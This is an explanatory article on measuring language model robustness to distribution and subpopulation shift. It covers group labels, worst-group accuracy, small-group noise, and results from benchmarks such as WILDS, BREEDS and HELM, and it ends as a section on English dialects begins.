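# Measuring language model robustness to distribution and subpopulation shift: group labels and knowledge of training data

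## What distribution shift and subpopulation shift are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. For example, a language model may be trained mostly on news stories and then used by people writing restaurant reviews. Subpopulation shift is the narrower case in which the same kinds of text, or the same groups of people, appear in training and testing but in different proportions. Both matter because a test score measures a model's performance on data like the test data, and the data the model is used on may be different.

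### Training, testing and loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. In a classification task, each example pairs an input x, such as an online comment, with a correct answer y, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right. Loss is a finer score that is high when the model assigns the correct answer a low probability and close to zero when it assigns a high one. For a model that predicts text, the usual loss on a text x is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. Researchers often convert this loss into perplexity. A perplexity of 32 corresponds to uncertainty among 32 equally likely next words, so lower is better. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss over all training examples, counting each one equally.

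In this setting, examples are drawn from a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible example. For decades, researchers tested language systems by randomly splitting one dataset into a training part and a test part, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers. Both parts then have the same distribution. This is useful because, if all examples are independent draws from one distribution, the loss on the test part is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new examples from that distribution, as Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) explain in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. This guarantee does not extend to examples from other distributions.

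An early handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, accidentally tested systems under distribution shift. Census workers had written the training data, and high-school students had written the official test data. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out samples from the training source did substantially worse on the students' writing. Thomas and colleagues note that Yann LeCun later built the MNIST dataset from the same material by spreading both populations across the training and test sets. This removed the shift by giving both sets a similar mix of writers, as a random split would.

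Language models are trained in stages, so distribution shift can occur in more than one place. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the text in a very large pretraining corpus. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples, for one task or for following instructions in general. Users may also skip further training and describe a task in the prompt. A shift can lie between the pretraining corpus and the fine-tuning data, between the fine-tuning data and the test data, or between the pretraining corpus and the test data. Hupkes and colleagues call this location the locus of the shift. Splitting the fine-tuning data at random into training and test sets removes the shift between those two sets, but not the shift between either set and the pretraining corpus.

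Some shift is unavoidable, since developers train on past text and people use the model on later text. To measure the effect, Thomas and colleagues pretrained small models (411 million parameters), each on web text from a single year, and tested each on the other years. They calculated the excess loss L(s, t) − L(t, t), where L(s, t) is the loss on year t of a model trained on year s, so that a year whose text is hard for every model to predict would not distort the comparison. The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and grew faster when the training year came before the test year, as it does in real use.

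### Groups as parts of a mixture

"Different data" is too loose a notion to measure. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) gave it a definite form in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. They treat all the data as a mixture of domains, where a domain is a set of examples with something in common, such as a source, an author or a period. Each domain d has its own fixed distribution P_d over inputs and correct answers. Training and test data are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

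P_train = Σ q_d^train P_d

P_test = Σ q_d^test P_d

The sums run over all domains. The weight q_d is the share of domain d in the data, and the weights in each mixture add up to 1. Drawing an example means picking a domain d with probability q_d and then picking an example from P_d. A corpus of 90% news and 10% reviews has the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and a test set of only reviews has the weights 0 and 1. Only the weights change between training and test, and the types of shift differ in which weights are zero.

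In domain generalization, every test domain has a training weight of zero. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies product reviews as favourable or not and is then applied to reviews of newly launched products, which its training data could not have contained. Researchers usually measure performance in this setting by the average error over the test data. Success depends on the new domains resembling the training domains in some useful way.

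In subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also appears in the training data, but in a different proportion. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019), a language model trained only on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on reviews, while one trained on 10% Yelp reviews and 90% newswire sentences reached 43. For the second model, the share of reviews goes from 10% in training to 100% in testing. Training minimizes the average loss, which gives news nine times the weight of reviews. Because the probabilities of all sentences must add up to 1, training raises the probability of news sentences at the expense of reviews. Oren and colleagues point out that this can happen however much training data there is.

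Because nobody knows how future data will be divided among the domains, researchers usually score a model's robustness to subpopulation shift by its result on the domain where it does worst. If the distribution within each domain stays the same, the model's average result on any mixture of those domains will be at least as good.

Some cases combine the two. In one WILDS dataset, a model predicts star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, and each reviewer counts as a domain. All the reviewers in the test set are new, as in domain generalization. But the score is the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, so a model has to do well on nearly all of them, which is the aim in subpopulation shift. The distinction can also be unclear in other datasets, for instance when a test domain appears only rarely in training.

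Changing the mixture weights can change a model's overall accuracy even if the model stays the same. On any mixture, overall accuracy is the weighted average Σ q_d a_d, where a_d is the model's accuracy on domain d. Suppose a model is right on 95% of examples from group A and 60% of examples from group B. When B makes up 10% of the data, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. When B makes up half, it falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, although accuracy on each group is unchanged. Each ten-point increase in B's share lowers overall accuracy by 3.5 points.

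Under subpopulation shift, someone who knows a model's accuracy on each group can use the same arithmetic to calculate its score on any future mixture of those groups without running another test. This isn't possible under domain generalization, because the accuracy on the new domain is unknown and measuring it requires examples from that domain.

The mixture is a simplification that real text does not always fit. Groups can overlap, as in the WILDS dataset of online comments, where one comment can mention both women and Muslims. "Domain" also has no precise definition, as Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge, and they use the word broadly for collections of text that differ in topic or style. The text inside a domain may also change, as news does from year to year, so P_d is not always fixed. Recent work still uses the simplification. *ProME* (2026), which is about training methods, defines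 subpopulation shift as a setting where the proportions of the groups may change but the distribution within each group stays the same. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) treats change over time separately from subpopulation shift. It tests subpopulation shift on comments grouped by demographic mentions, and change over time on news from different years.

Hupkes and colleagues also classify shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the correct answer to each stays the same. In label shift, as they use the term, the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. The mixture can represent both kinds of shift because each P_d is a joint distribution over inputs and answers.

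### Robustness to small edits

People also use "robustness" to mean that a model gives the same answer after someone adds a typo to the question, which is much easier to test. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, cover both meanings with one definition. A model trained on data from a distribution D is robust to the extent that it performs well on data from another distribution D′. The two meanings differ in whether testers make D′ by altering existing inputs or collect data that differs naturally.

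A tester can measure robustness to altered inputs with almost any example. The tester takes a question, misspells a word or removes the capitals, and compares the model's answers to the two versions. Because both versions come from the same question, the tester doesn't need to know which group it belongs to or what data the model was trained on. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built *Brittlebench* this way, and their software can in principle apply its edits to any text benchmark. Typos alone lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, by roughly 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialized knowledge in 57 subjects. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level edit lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found smaller losses on French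 inputs. Six models lost between 0.89 and 4.02 percentage points when the inputs had heavy keyboard typos.

These tests assume that the edit doesn't change the correct answer. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of their edited questions, and had experts label some of the riskier ones. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the information that mattered. But Wang and colleagues cite a study of earlier editing techniques in which a significant portion of the altered examples no longer had the same answer, or human raters disagreed about them.

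A model that does well on edited inputs may not do well under natural shift. In the evidence Wang and colleagues had in 2021, robustness to artificial alterations brought little or no robustness to natural shift in image recognition, and few people had studied the question for text. One reason for caution is that adding typos to a test set doesn't change the proportion of examples from each domain, since a news story with typos is still a news story.

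### The two requirements in HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published in 2022 by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, evaluated 30 language models from 12 organizations on a common set of tasks. Robustness was one of its seven kinds of measurement, and HELM tested it by editing inputs rather than by shifting the distribution. The researchers made mild changes to each input, such as common misspellings and altered capitalization, and counted the model's worst result across the versions. For two datasets, they also made edits that changed the correct answer, to see whether the model's answer changed with it. They called all of this "local" robustness because it concerns the immediate neighbourhood of each example. Some of the effects were large. For example, TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on NarrativeQA, a question-answering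 task.

HELM did not measure robustness to distribution or subpopulation shift. Liang and colleagues considered it important but harder to measure, and said that measuring it requires test data with "explicit domain/subpopulation annotations" and information about the models' training data. HELM was meant to cover many models while assuming little about how they were built. Some were open, some were available only through a restricted interface, and some were closed. For models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the training data and even its size were often unknown.

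Group labels, the annotations in HELM's statement, make it possible to compute an accuracy for each group. In the calculation above, someone without labels would see only 91.5% or 77.5%. HELM reported accuracy by group where a dataset already came with labels, such as a speaker's gender or nationality, but most of its tasks had none.

Group labels can show that a model does worse on group B than on group A, but we need information about the training data to tell whether B was rare in training or its examples are harder. Only rarity in training has to do with shift. A model can also look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out. Hupkes and colleagues found many studies in which researchers assumed there was a shift without checking, sometimes because they had no access to the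 training data. They call this "assumed shift".

Testers are in a better position to measure shift when they do some of the training themselves. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models and used timestamps and IP addresses to group the prompts by period, type of user and region. They fine-tuned models on prompts from one group and tested them on another. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on data from the test group, leaving out the test prompts. A language model acting as judge preferred the comparison model's answer 73% of the time on average, though this figure doesn't measure how much worse the other model's answers were. Seegmiller and Preum didn't control the pretraining data, but it was the same for both models in each comparison,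 so the result concerns the shift between the fine-tuning data and the test data.

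## Why average accuracy cannot show a failure on one group

Group labels are the first of HELM's two requirements. Without them, a tester sees only a model's average accuracy, and two models with the same average can have very different accuracy on a given group. Even with labels, the accuracy measured on each group is less certain than the average because each group contains fewer examples than the whole test set.

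### Measuring accuracy by group

The measurement begins like any other test. A tester runs the model on every test example and marks each answer right or wrong. The tester then sorts the marks by group label and computes, for each group g,

a_g = (right answers in group g) / n_g

where n_g is the number of test examples in the group. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, call this the standard approach to disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring performance separately on each group.

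A tester with only a few groups can report the accuracy a_g on each one, but a summary figure is easier to use when there are hundreds of groups or many models to compare. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest a_g. The 10th percentile of a_g, which a tenth of the groups fall below, is less extreme. A reweighted average replaces the groups' proportions in the test set with weights that the tester chooses. With equal weights for G groups, it is (1/G) Σ a_g, which equals the accuracy on a test set with the same number of examples from each group. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this equally weighted average "adjusted accuracy" in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*.

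In WILDS, Koh and colleagues use all three measures. They report the 10th percentile of accuracy across Amazon reviewers and the accuracy on the worst group for a classifier of toxic comments. For photographs of wheat fields, they average accuracy over photo sessions so that each session counts equally, however many images it has.

Per-group accuracy can reveal differences between models with similar averages. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compared fake-news detectors on Chinese posts about different subjects. Two detectors averaged 91.58% and 91.63%, but on their weakest subjects they scored 86.96% and 89.66%. A third averaged 88.65%, with 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science. In *BoardSafety* (2026), a test of whether language models can judge the safe use of electronic circuit boards, Google's Gemma-3-12B was right on 69.13% of all cases, but on only 8 of the 41 cases (19.5%)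 that left out information needed for a verdict. Standard leaderboards rarely report breakdowns by group, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Two models with the same average

The model from the earlier example has 95% accuracy on group A and 60% on group B. When B makes up 10% of the data, this model and one that scores 91.5% on both groups each have a 0.915 probability of answering a randomly drawn example correctly. A tester who records only whether each answer was right therefore can't tell the two models apart. A larger test set doesn't help, since it only measures the 91.5% more precisely. The tester could read the examples and sort them into A and B, but that would be adding group labels.

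With an average of 91.5%, B's accuracy could be anything from 15% to 100%. It would be 15% if the model were right on every example from A, and 100% if A's accuracy were about 90.6%.

The difference between the two models appears when the proportions change. Subtracting the average accuracy under the training proportions from the average under the test proportions gives

A_test − A_train = Σ q_g^test a_g − Σ q_g^train a_g = Σ (q_g^test − q_g^train) a_g

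With two groups, if B's share rises by δ, A's share falls by δ and average accuracy changes by δ(a_B − a_A). In the earlier move from 10% to 50% B, the uneven model's average changes by 0.4 × (60 − 95) = −14 points, while the even model's stays the same. Someone who knows the new proportions but not the group accuracies cannot predict the change.

The formula no longer holds if the examples within a group change as well. In another WILDS dataset, the task is to identify the use of land or buildings in satellite images. A model trained on images from before 2013 averaged 59.7% on new images from the same years and 53.0% on images from 2016 onwards. Its accuracy on the older images ranged from about 58% to 70% across five world regions, so reweighting those regions could not have lowered the average to 53.0%. The images within regions must have changed. Accuracy for Africa fell by almost 37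 points, from 69.1% to 32.3%, while the average fell by less than 7. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of one existing method dropped by about 34.7% when the researchers deliberately changed the distribution within the minority group in a dataset of face photographs.

The formula also assumes a fixed model, because retraining on different proportions changes the group accuracies. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated this in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, using a model that predicts from tables of data. They kept four groups equal in size in the test set and varied their shares of the training data. When the two majority groups made up 90% of the training data, the equal-weight average accuracy was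 about 66% and worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

### What a tester can say without labels

Suppose a tester knows a model's overall error rate e, and knows that some group makes up a fraction α of the data, but not which examples belong to it. The model's mistakes make up a fraction e of the data. If e is smaller than α, the worst case is a group that contains every mistake, and its error rate is e/α. If e is at least as large as α, the group could consist entirely of mistakes. The highest possible error rate is therefore

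min(1, e/α)

For e = 8.5% and α = 10%, the bound is 85%, which matches the lowest possible accuracy of 15% found above. The uneven model's actual error rate on group B was 40%, less than half the bound.

The bound holds for every group of at least that size, including groups nobody has defined. The same reasoning applies to loss. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that the average loss on the worst α fraction of examples is an upper bound on the loss of an unknown worst group, provided α is close to the size of the smallest group. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

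However, the bound is too pessimistic to use as a measurement. The worst subset consists of the model's mistakes, which someone could pick out only after seeing which answers were wrong. Members of a real group share something like a topic or an author, and the model usually gets many of them right. The bound also depends only on e and α, so it gives the same 85% error rate for the even model, whose error rate on B is 8.5%. For any model with an overall error rate of 10% or more, the bound allows a tenth of the data to have no right answers. To guarantee 60% accuracy on every tenth of the data, a model would need an overall accuracy of 96%.

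A tester who knows something about the examples can get a less pessimistic figure. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) lets the tester choose attributes such as age, race or the length of a prompt. The method estimates the expected loss for each combination of attributes, then averages it over the worst α fraction of the population. Subsets can then be selected only by those attributes, not by whether the model happened to be right. If the attributes include the whole input and its correct answer, the method gives the pessimistic bound again.

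Li and colleagues also fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest group size at which the guarantee still holds. For the 8.5% error rate above and a limit of 40%, the simple bound gives 8.5/40, or about 21% of the data. Their method doesn't require anyone to list the groups in advance, which helps when a model fails on a combination such as older people of one race. But the tester still needs the attributes of each test example, and these are a form of group label.

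Software can also infer groups from the model's behaviour. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) did this for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 language models. They clustered questions for which a model's output probabilities were similar, and measured how evenly the model performed across the clusters. They then removed overly similar questions so that no cluster dominated. Average accuracy shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which has biomedical questions, but stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, which has general yes-or-no questions. They also followed two OLMo 2 models through pretraining. Performance became less even across clusters early on, then steadily more even, while average accuracy improved only slightly.

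Inferred clusters can show that performance varies in ways the average hides. But they may not match the groups a tester cares about, such as speakers of one dialect. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also acknowledge that the clusters may be sensitive to the clustering method.

### Noise in small groups

With labels, the tester can measure each group's accuracy, but the result may be imprecise. If a group has n independent test examples and accuracy a, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). At 60% accuracy and 100 examples, that is roughly ±10 points. With 1,000 test examples, 10% of them from group B, the tester could measure the uneven model's average accuracy to within about 2 points, but its measured accuracy on B could be between 50% and 70%. Halving a group's margin of error takes four times as many examples from that group.

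Groups also shrink quickly when testers combine attributes. Herlihy and colleagues describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, 8 had fewer than ten patients.

A small group can still be enough to show a large failure. Gemma got 8 of 41 answers right, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 34% for its accuracy on the group, far below its overall accuracy of 69%. Detecting a smaller difference would take more data.

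Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be lower than the true value, because it is the lowest of several noisy results. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 16 groups, and each group has 100 test examples. The measured accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The lowest of 16 such results is on average about 1.77 standard deviations below the true value, so the expected worst-group accuracy is about 73%. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022) attributes this bias to uncertainty about which group is really the worst, which the calculation ignores by assuming it is the group with the lowest measured accuracy.

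The bias grows with the number of groups. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, built image datasets with 400 groups each. If the example above had 400 equally good groups, the expected minimum would be about 68%. (Their approximation, the mean minus √(2 log G) standard deviations, overstates the drop when there are few groups. For 16 groups, it gives a minimum of 70.6%.) Worst-group figures are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks with different numbers or sizes of groups.

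Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that six common measures of the gap between groups, including the difference between the best and worst group, all exaggerate the true differences. Intervals for these measures usually come from the bootstrap, which recomputes the measure on many random resamples of the test data. Lum et al. simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and computed 95% intervals for the variance between groups. In 1,000 runs, none of the intervals contained the true value of zero. After they subtracted the variance due to sampling and resampling, more than 99% of the intervals contained it. On census data, an income classifier had seemed to identify a larger share of high earners in some racial and age groups than in others, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after the correction.

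### Remedies for noise

The most direct remedy is more examples per group. For the dataset of toxic comments, Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the original test set and merged small groups, so that each had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments. At 60% accuracy, 500 examples give a margin of error of about 4 points. But because they combined comments mentioning Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists into "other religions", the merged group's average could again hide a failure on one of these groups.

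Percentiles depend less on a single unlucky group, and testers can compare them with what chance alone would produce. In the Amazon dataset, each reviewer in the test set had 75 reviews. The model's average accuracy was 71.9%, and its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.8%. If the model had been equally accurate for every reviewer, random variation would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. Chance does not explain the remaining gap of nearly 12 points.

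Mussard and colleagues propose a similar compromise, the average accuracy over the few worst groups. They tested it as a way to choose settings for one training method on six image datasets. With 64 groups, choosing by the average of the three worst groups instead of the single worst group gave higher final worst-group accuracy on five of the six datasets. On the bird images, worst-group accuracy was 94.16% instead of 84.17%.

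Another remedy, cross-fitting, uses separate data to choose the worst group and to measure its accuracy. The tester finds the worst group on one part of the test data, measures that group's accuracy on the rest, then swaps the two parts and repeats. If a group did badly on the first part by chance, that bad luck does not affect its accuracy on the second. The result can slightly overestimate the worst group's accuracy, because the chosen group is sometimes not the true worst one.

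Averaging over repeated tests makes a worst-group figure steadier, but doesn't remove its bias if the tester takes the minimum each time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) is unusually explicit about such choices. Its worst-group value is the worst group's result within each run, averaged over 100 divisions of the data with 50 runs each. The intervals account for the overlap between divisions, and the tests of differences between methods account for the number of groups (six). They don't account for how the researchers chose the groups.

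Testers can also pool information across groups. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, start from two extremes. A group's own accuracy is correct on average but noisy when the group is small, while the overall accuracy is stable but wrong for any group that differs from the rest. A simple compromise is

estimate = w × a_g + (1 − w) × overall accuracy, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the group's accuracy and τ is the typical spread of true accuracies between groups. If τ is 10 points and the overall accuracy is 91.5%, a group that scores 60% on 25 examples gets an estimate of about 75%. With 400 examples, the estimate is about 62%. SureMap refines this by learning from the data how much to pool, and by letting groups that share an attribute inform one another. Herlihy and colleagues do something similar with regression, and found their estimates considerably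 more accurate than the standard approach, especially for small groups. The cost is visible in the example. If the group's true accuracy really is 60%, pooling hides half of the failure, and it does so most for the smallest groups.

### The objection to a single worst-group figure

Worst-group accuracy, even when measured precisely, ignores every other group. A model with 61% accuracy on both A and B would have a higher worst-group accuracy than the uneven model, 61% to 60%, but would make more than four times as many mistakes on data with 10% from group B. A model can also improve on every group except the worst and its score will not change. The worst group may also be one whose examples are hard for any model.

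The argument for the measure depends on the guarantee described earlier, that the average on any mixture of the same groups will be at least as high as the worst group's score. Li and colleagues also connect their worst-case measure to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that do the most for the worst-off group. They add a practical reason: people whom a system serves badly may stop using it, which can make their group even rarer in later data.

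An equal-weight average includes every group, but good results on some groups can offset a failure on another. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, average accuracy was 66%, but accuracy on the worst group was 31%. If a tester publishes the accuracy and size of every group, readers can compute whichever summary they need and its margin of error.

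## Text benchmarks with group labels and what they found

A disparity is a difference in accuracy between two groups. Group labels are enough to measure a disparity, but not to show that a shift caused it.

WILDS contains three datasets of text or code. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained model on each with ordinary training, using DistilBERT for comments and reviews and CodeGPT for code.

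### Toxic comments

In CivilComments, each example is a comment on an online article, and the model predicts whether people would rate it toxic. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the majority's rating is the correct answer. Crowdworkers also marked which of eight identities the comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Because these labels don't identify who wrote the comment, the dataset can't be used to test whether a classifier treats Black authors worse than white ones.

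Koh and colleagues split the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. With only one accuracy figure per identity, a classifier could score the same on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. They split the data at random by article, so comments on the same article never appear in both training and test. The training set has 269,038 comments and the test set has 133,782. A model's score is its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any of the 16 groups.

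After ordinary training, average accuracy was 92.2% and worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. Part of the gap arose because toxic comments are a minority of the data and the model did worse on them in general. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. But accuracy still differed between identities after similar rebalancing. The model wrongly flagged about 28% of the non-toxic comments that mentioned Black people, compared with 7% of those that mentioned Christians.

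The 36-point gap is a disparity. All 16 groups appear in the training data, but some appear rarely, which may well be a cause. Training a model only on comments that mention one identity, and seeing whether it does better, would test this directly. Koh and colleagues couldn't do this because comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data, which is too little to train a good classifier. They also point out that crowdworkers may disagree more about comments on some identities. The correct answers for those groups would then be noisier, and any model would score lower on them.

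### Amazon reviews

Koh and colleagues trained the model to predict star ratings, using 245,502 Amazon reviews by 1,252 people, and tested it on reviews by 1,334 other people. Average accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%.

The gap between the average and the 10th percentile was almost the same for reviewers the model had seen in training as for new reviewers. On new reviews by 626 of the training reviewers, average accuracy was 74.7% and the 10th percentile was 57.3%, a gap of 17.4 points. The gap for new reviewers was 18.1 points.

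These numbers reflect both a shift and a disparity. Koh and colleagues assigned reviewers to the two sets at random, so the sets should be about equally hard. That makes the drop of 2.8 points in average accuracy a reasonable estimate of the effect of the shift to new reviewers. The much larger gap between reviewers is a disparity. None of the new reviewers appear in the training data, so differences in their share of it can't explain the gap. Some may write less like the training reviewers than others do, and some may write reviews that don't reveal their rating. For example, one training review calls a pair of shoes "decent", complains that the color fades very quickly, and gives five stars.

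### Code completion

Py150 contains 150,000 files of Python code from 8,421 GitHub repositories (software projects). The model reads the code up to some point and predicts the next token, which is a name, symbol or other small piece of code. Each repository is a group. Koh and colleagues trained the model on 79,866 files from 5,477 repositories, then tested it on other files from the same repositories and on 39,974 files from 2,471 new ones. They scored only the predictions of class and method names, which make up about 12% of the tokens, because developers mostly use autocomplete for these.

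On the Py150 code-completion benchmark, accuracy on class and method names was 75.4% in repositories seen in training and 67.9% in new ones. Accuracy across all tokens fell less, from 74.5% to 69.6%, because punctuation and keywords are much the same in every project.

This is the clearest shift of the three. Koh et al. chose the new repositories at random, so their code should be about as hard to predict as the code in the known ones. They could also make sure that none of the new repositories in the test had appeared in CodeGPT's pretraining data, but only because they knew what that data was. CodeGPT's developers had pretrained it on CodeSearchNet, a collection of code that overlaps with Py150, so Koh et al. put every repository from CodeSearchNet in the training set.

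### The shifts that WILDS left out

WILDS includes only datasets with a large drop in accuracy. Koh and colleagues also describe several shifts that they tested and left out, including four that involved predicting star ratings from reviews.

Two of these were shifts over time. A model trained on a million Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 was right on 76.0% of reviews from 2014 to 2018. A model trained on reviews from the later period was at most 1.1 percentage points more accurate in any year. In the same comparison on Yelp reviews, the largest gap was about 3 points.

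Another shift tested was to new reviewers on Yelp. Average accuracy was 70.9% for known reviewers and 71.5% for new ones, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 56% in both groups. Each reviewer had 25 test reviews, so 56% means 14 right answers. If the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at about 60%, or 15 right answers.

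The results for Amazon product categories were mixed. A model trained on reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics was 75.4% accurate on those categories. On unseen categories, its accuracy ranged from 69.4% for luxury beauty products to 91.2% for gift cards. Gift-card reviews must be easier, since a shift is unlikely to raise accuracy by 16 points. To account for differences in difficulty, Koh and colleagues trained separate models on the test categories. The model trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0% on clothing, compared with 75.2% for the original model. For pet supplies, the figures were 78.8% and 76.8%. Most other categories showed a smaller gap or none. However, some of the comparison models were trained on far fewer reviews, which may have hidden part of the accuracy lost to the shift.

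Koh and colleagues also found a large disparity between racial groups that distribution shift did not explain. The data were records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the model predicted who had one. At a threshold that caught 60% of all weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians gave 13.1% for that group, so more representative training data didn't help. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, so they were not rare in the training data. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing.

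Choosing datasets with large drops makes sense for a benchmark of training methods, because a better method has little room to show an improvement where ordinary training already does well. Given this selection, though, the average drop in WILDS is not an estimate of the drop from a typical shift. Koh and colleagues examined five shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews and kept only one, and even in that one, performance fell by less than 3 points on average when models were tested on new reviewers. WILDS is good evidence that large drops occur in real applications, but it doesn't show how common they are.

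### Controlling which groups a model sees

Datasets like these contain only the groups that someone recorded. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) creates groups from labels that a dataset already has. It merges similar classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so that specific classes such as "Dalmatian" become part of a superclass such as "dog". The superclass becomes the correct answer, and the original classes could then serve as group labels with no new annotation.

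For each superclass, Santurkar and colleagues divided the classes at random between training and test. A model might learn what a dog is from poodles and terriers, and see Dalmatians only in the test. They call this subpopulation shift, but in WILDS terminology it is domain generalization, because the test groups have a training weight of zero. The same method could produce a milder shift if every class appeared in both sets and only the proportions differed.

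The classes in a superclass need to share something a model can learn. Santurkar and colleagues started from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, but had to revise it by hand. For example, WordNet groups umbrellas with roofs because both are coverings, although they look quite different. The revised hierarchy gave four tasks, one of which has 13 superclasses with 20 classes each.

Models given standard training lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases. To check that the tasks were reasonable, the researchers showed people training images sorted into two unnamed superclasses and asked them to place test images in one or the other. People did only slightly worse on the new classes than on the familiar ones, which shows that the training images contain enough information to recognize the new classes. The comparison doesn't measure how far models fall short of people, because the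 models had the harder task of choosing among at least 13 superclasses.

The drop in BREEDS results from a shift, because both sets of images come from the same dataset and the random division should make them about equally hard. Researchers could build a similar benchmark from text that has a hierarchy of topics, but it would be harder to keep a group out of training, because a pretrained language model may have been trained on a great deal of text about the held-out topics before fine-tuning.

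### The first broad results for prompted models

Researchers who only prompt a language model can use group labels to compare its performance across groups, even though they have no training set to split. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* did this in 2022.

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models included tests of how well models predict text from different groups. It measured this in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's probabilities. As with perplexity, a lower number means better prediction. On a collection of tweets, the best model, Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT, needed 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English, about 40% more. Every model needed more than 2.0 for African American English, and almost every model needed less than 1.9 for White English. On a collection of texts from four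 regions, models did better on English from the United States and East Africa than on English from India and Hong Kong. They also did slightly worse on women's texts than on men's.

The disparity between the two sets of tweets may come from their different content, which could make one set harder for any model to predict. The available information about training data doesn't establish the cause either. Models trained on The Pile, a large public corpus, were the best at predicting other text from The Pile, but two of them, from Anthropic and from Microsoft and NVIDIA, did worse on the tweets and regional texts than some models trained on other data.

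HELM also tested models on CivilComments, with five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Most models had an accuracy of 55% or lower, and guessing would give 50%. The best, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, reached 66.8%. An Anthropic model was right on 62.8% of comments that mentioned Christians and 54.7% of those that mentioned Muslims. OPT was right on 51.3% of comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% of those that mentioned white people, but this near-equal accuracy means little because the model was close to guessing on both groups. When HELM made small edits to the text and counted the worst result for each comment, OPT's accuracy fell to 8.8% on comments that mentioned Black people and 24.3% on those that mentioned white people.

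### English dialects and second-language English

More recent studies often control for differences in content by testing models on the same question in standard English and in another variety of English.

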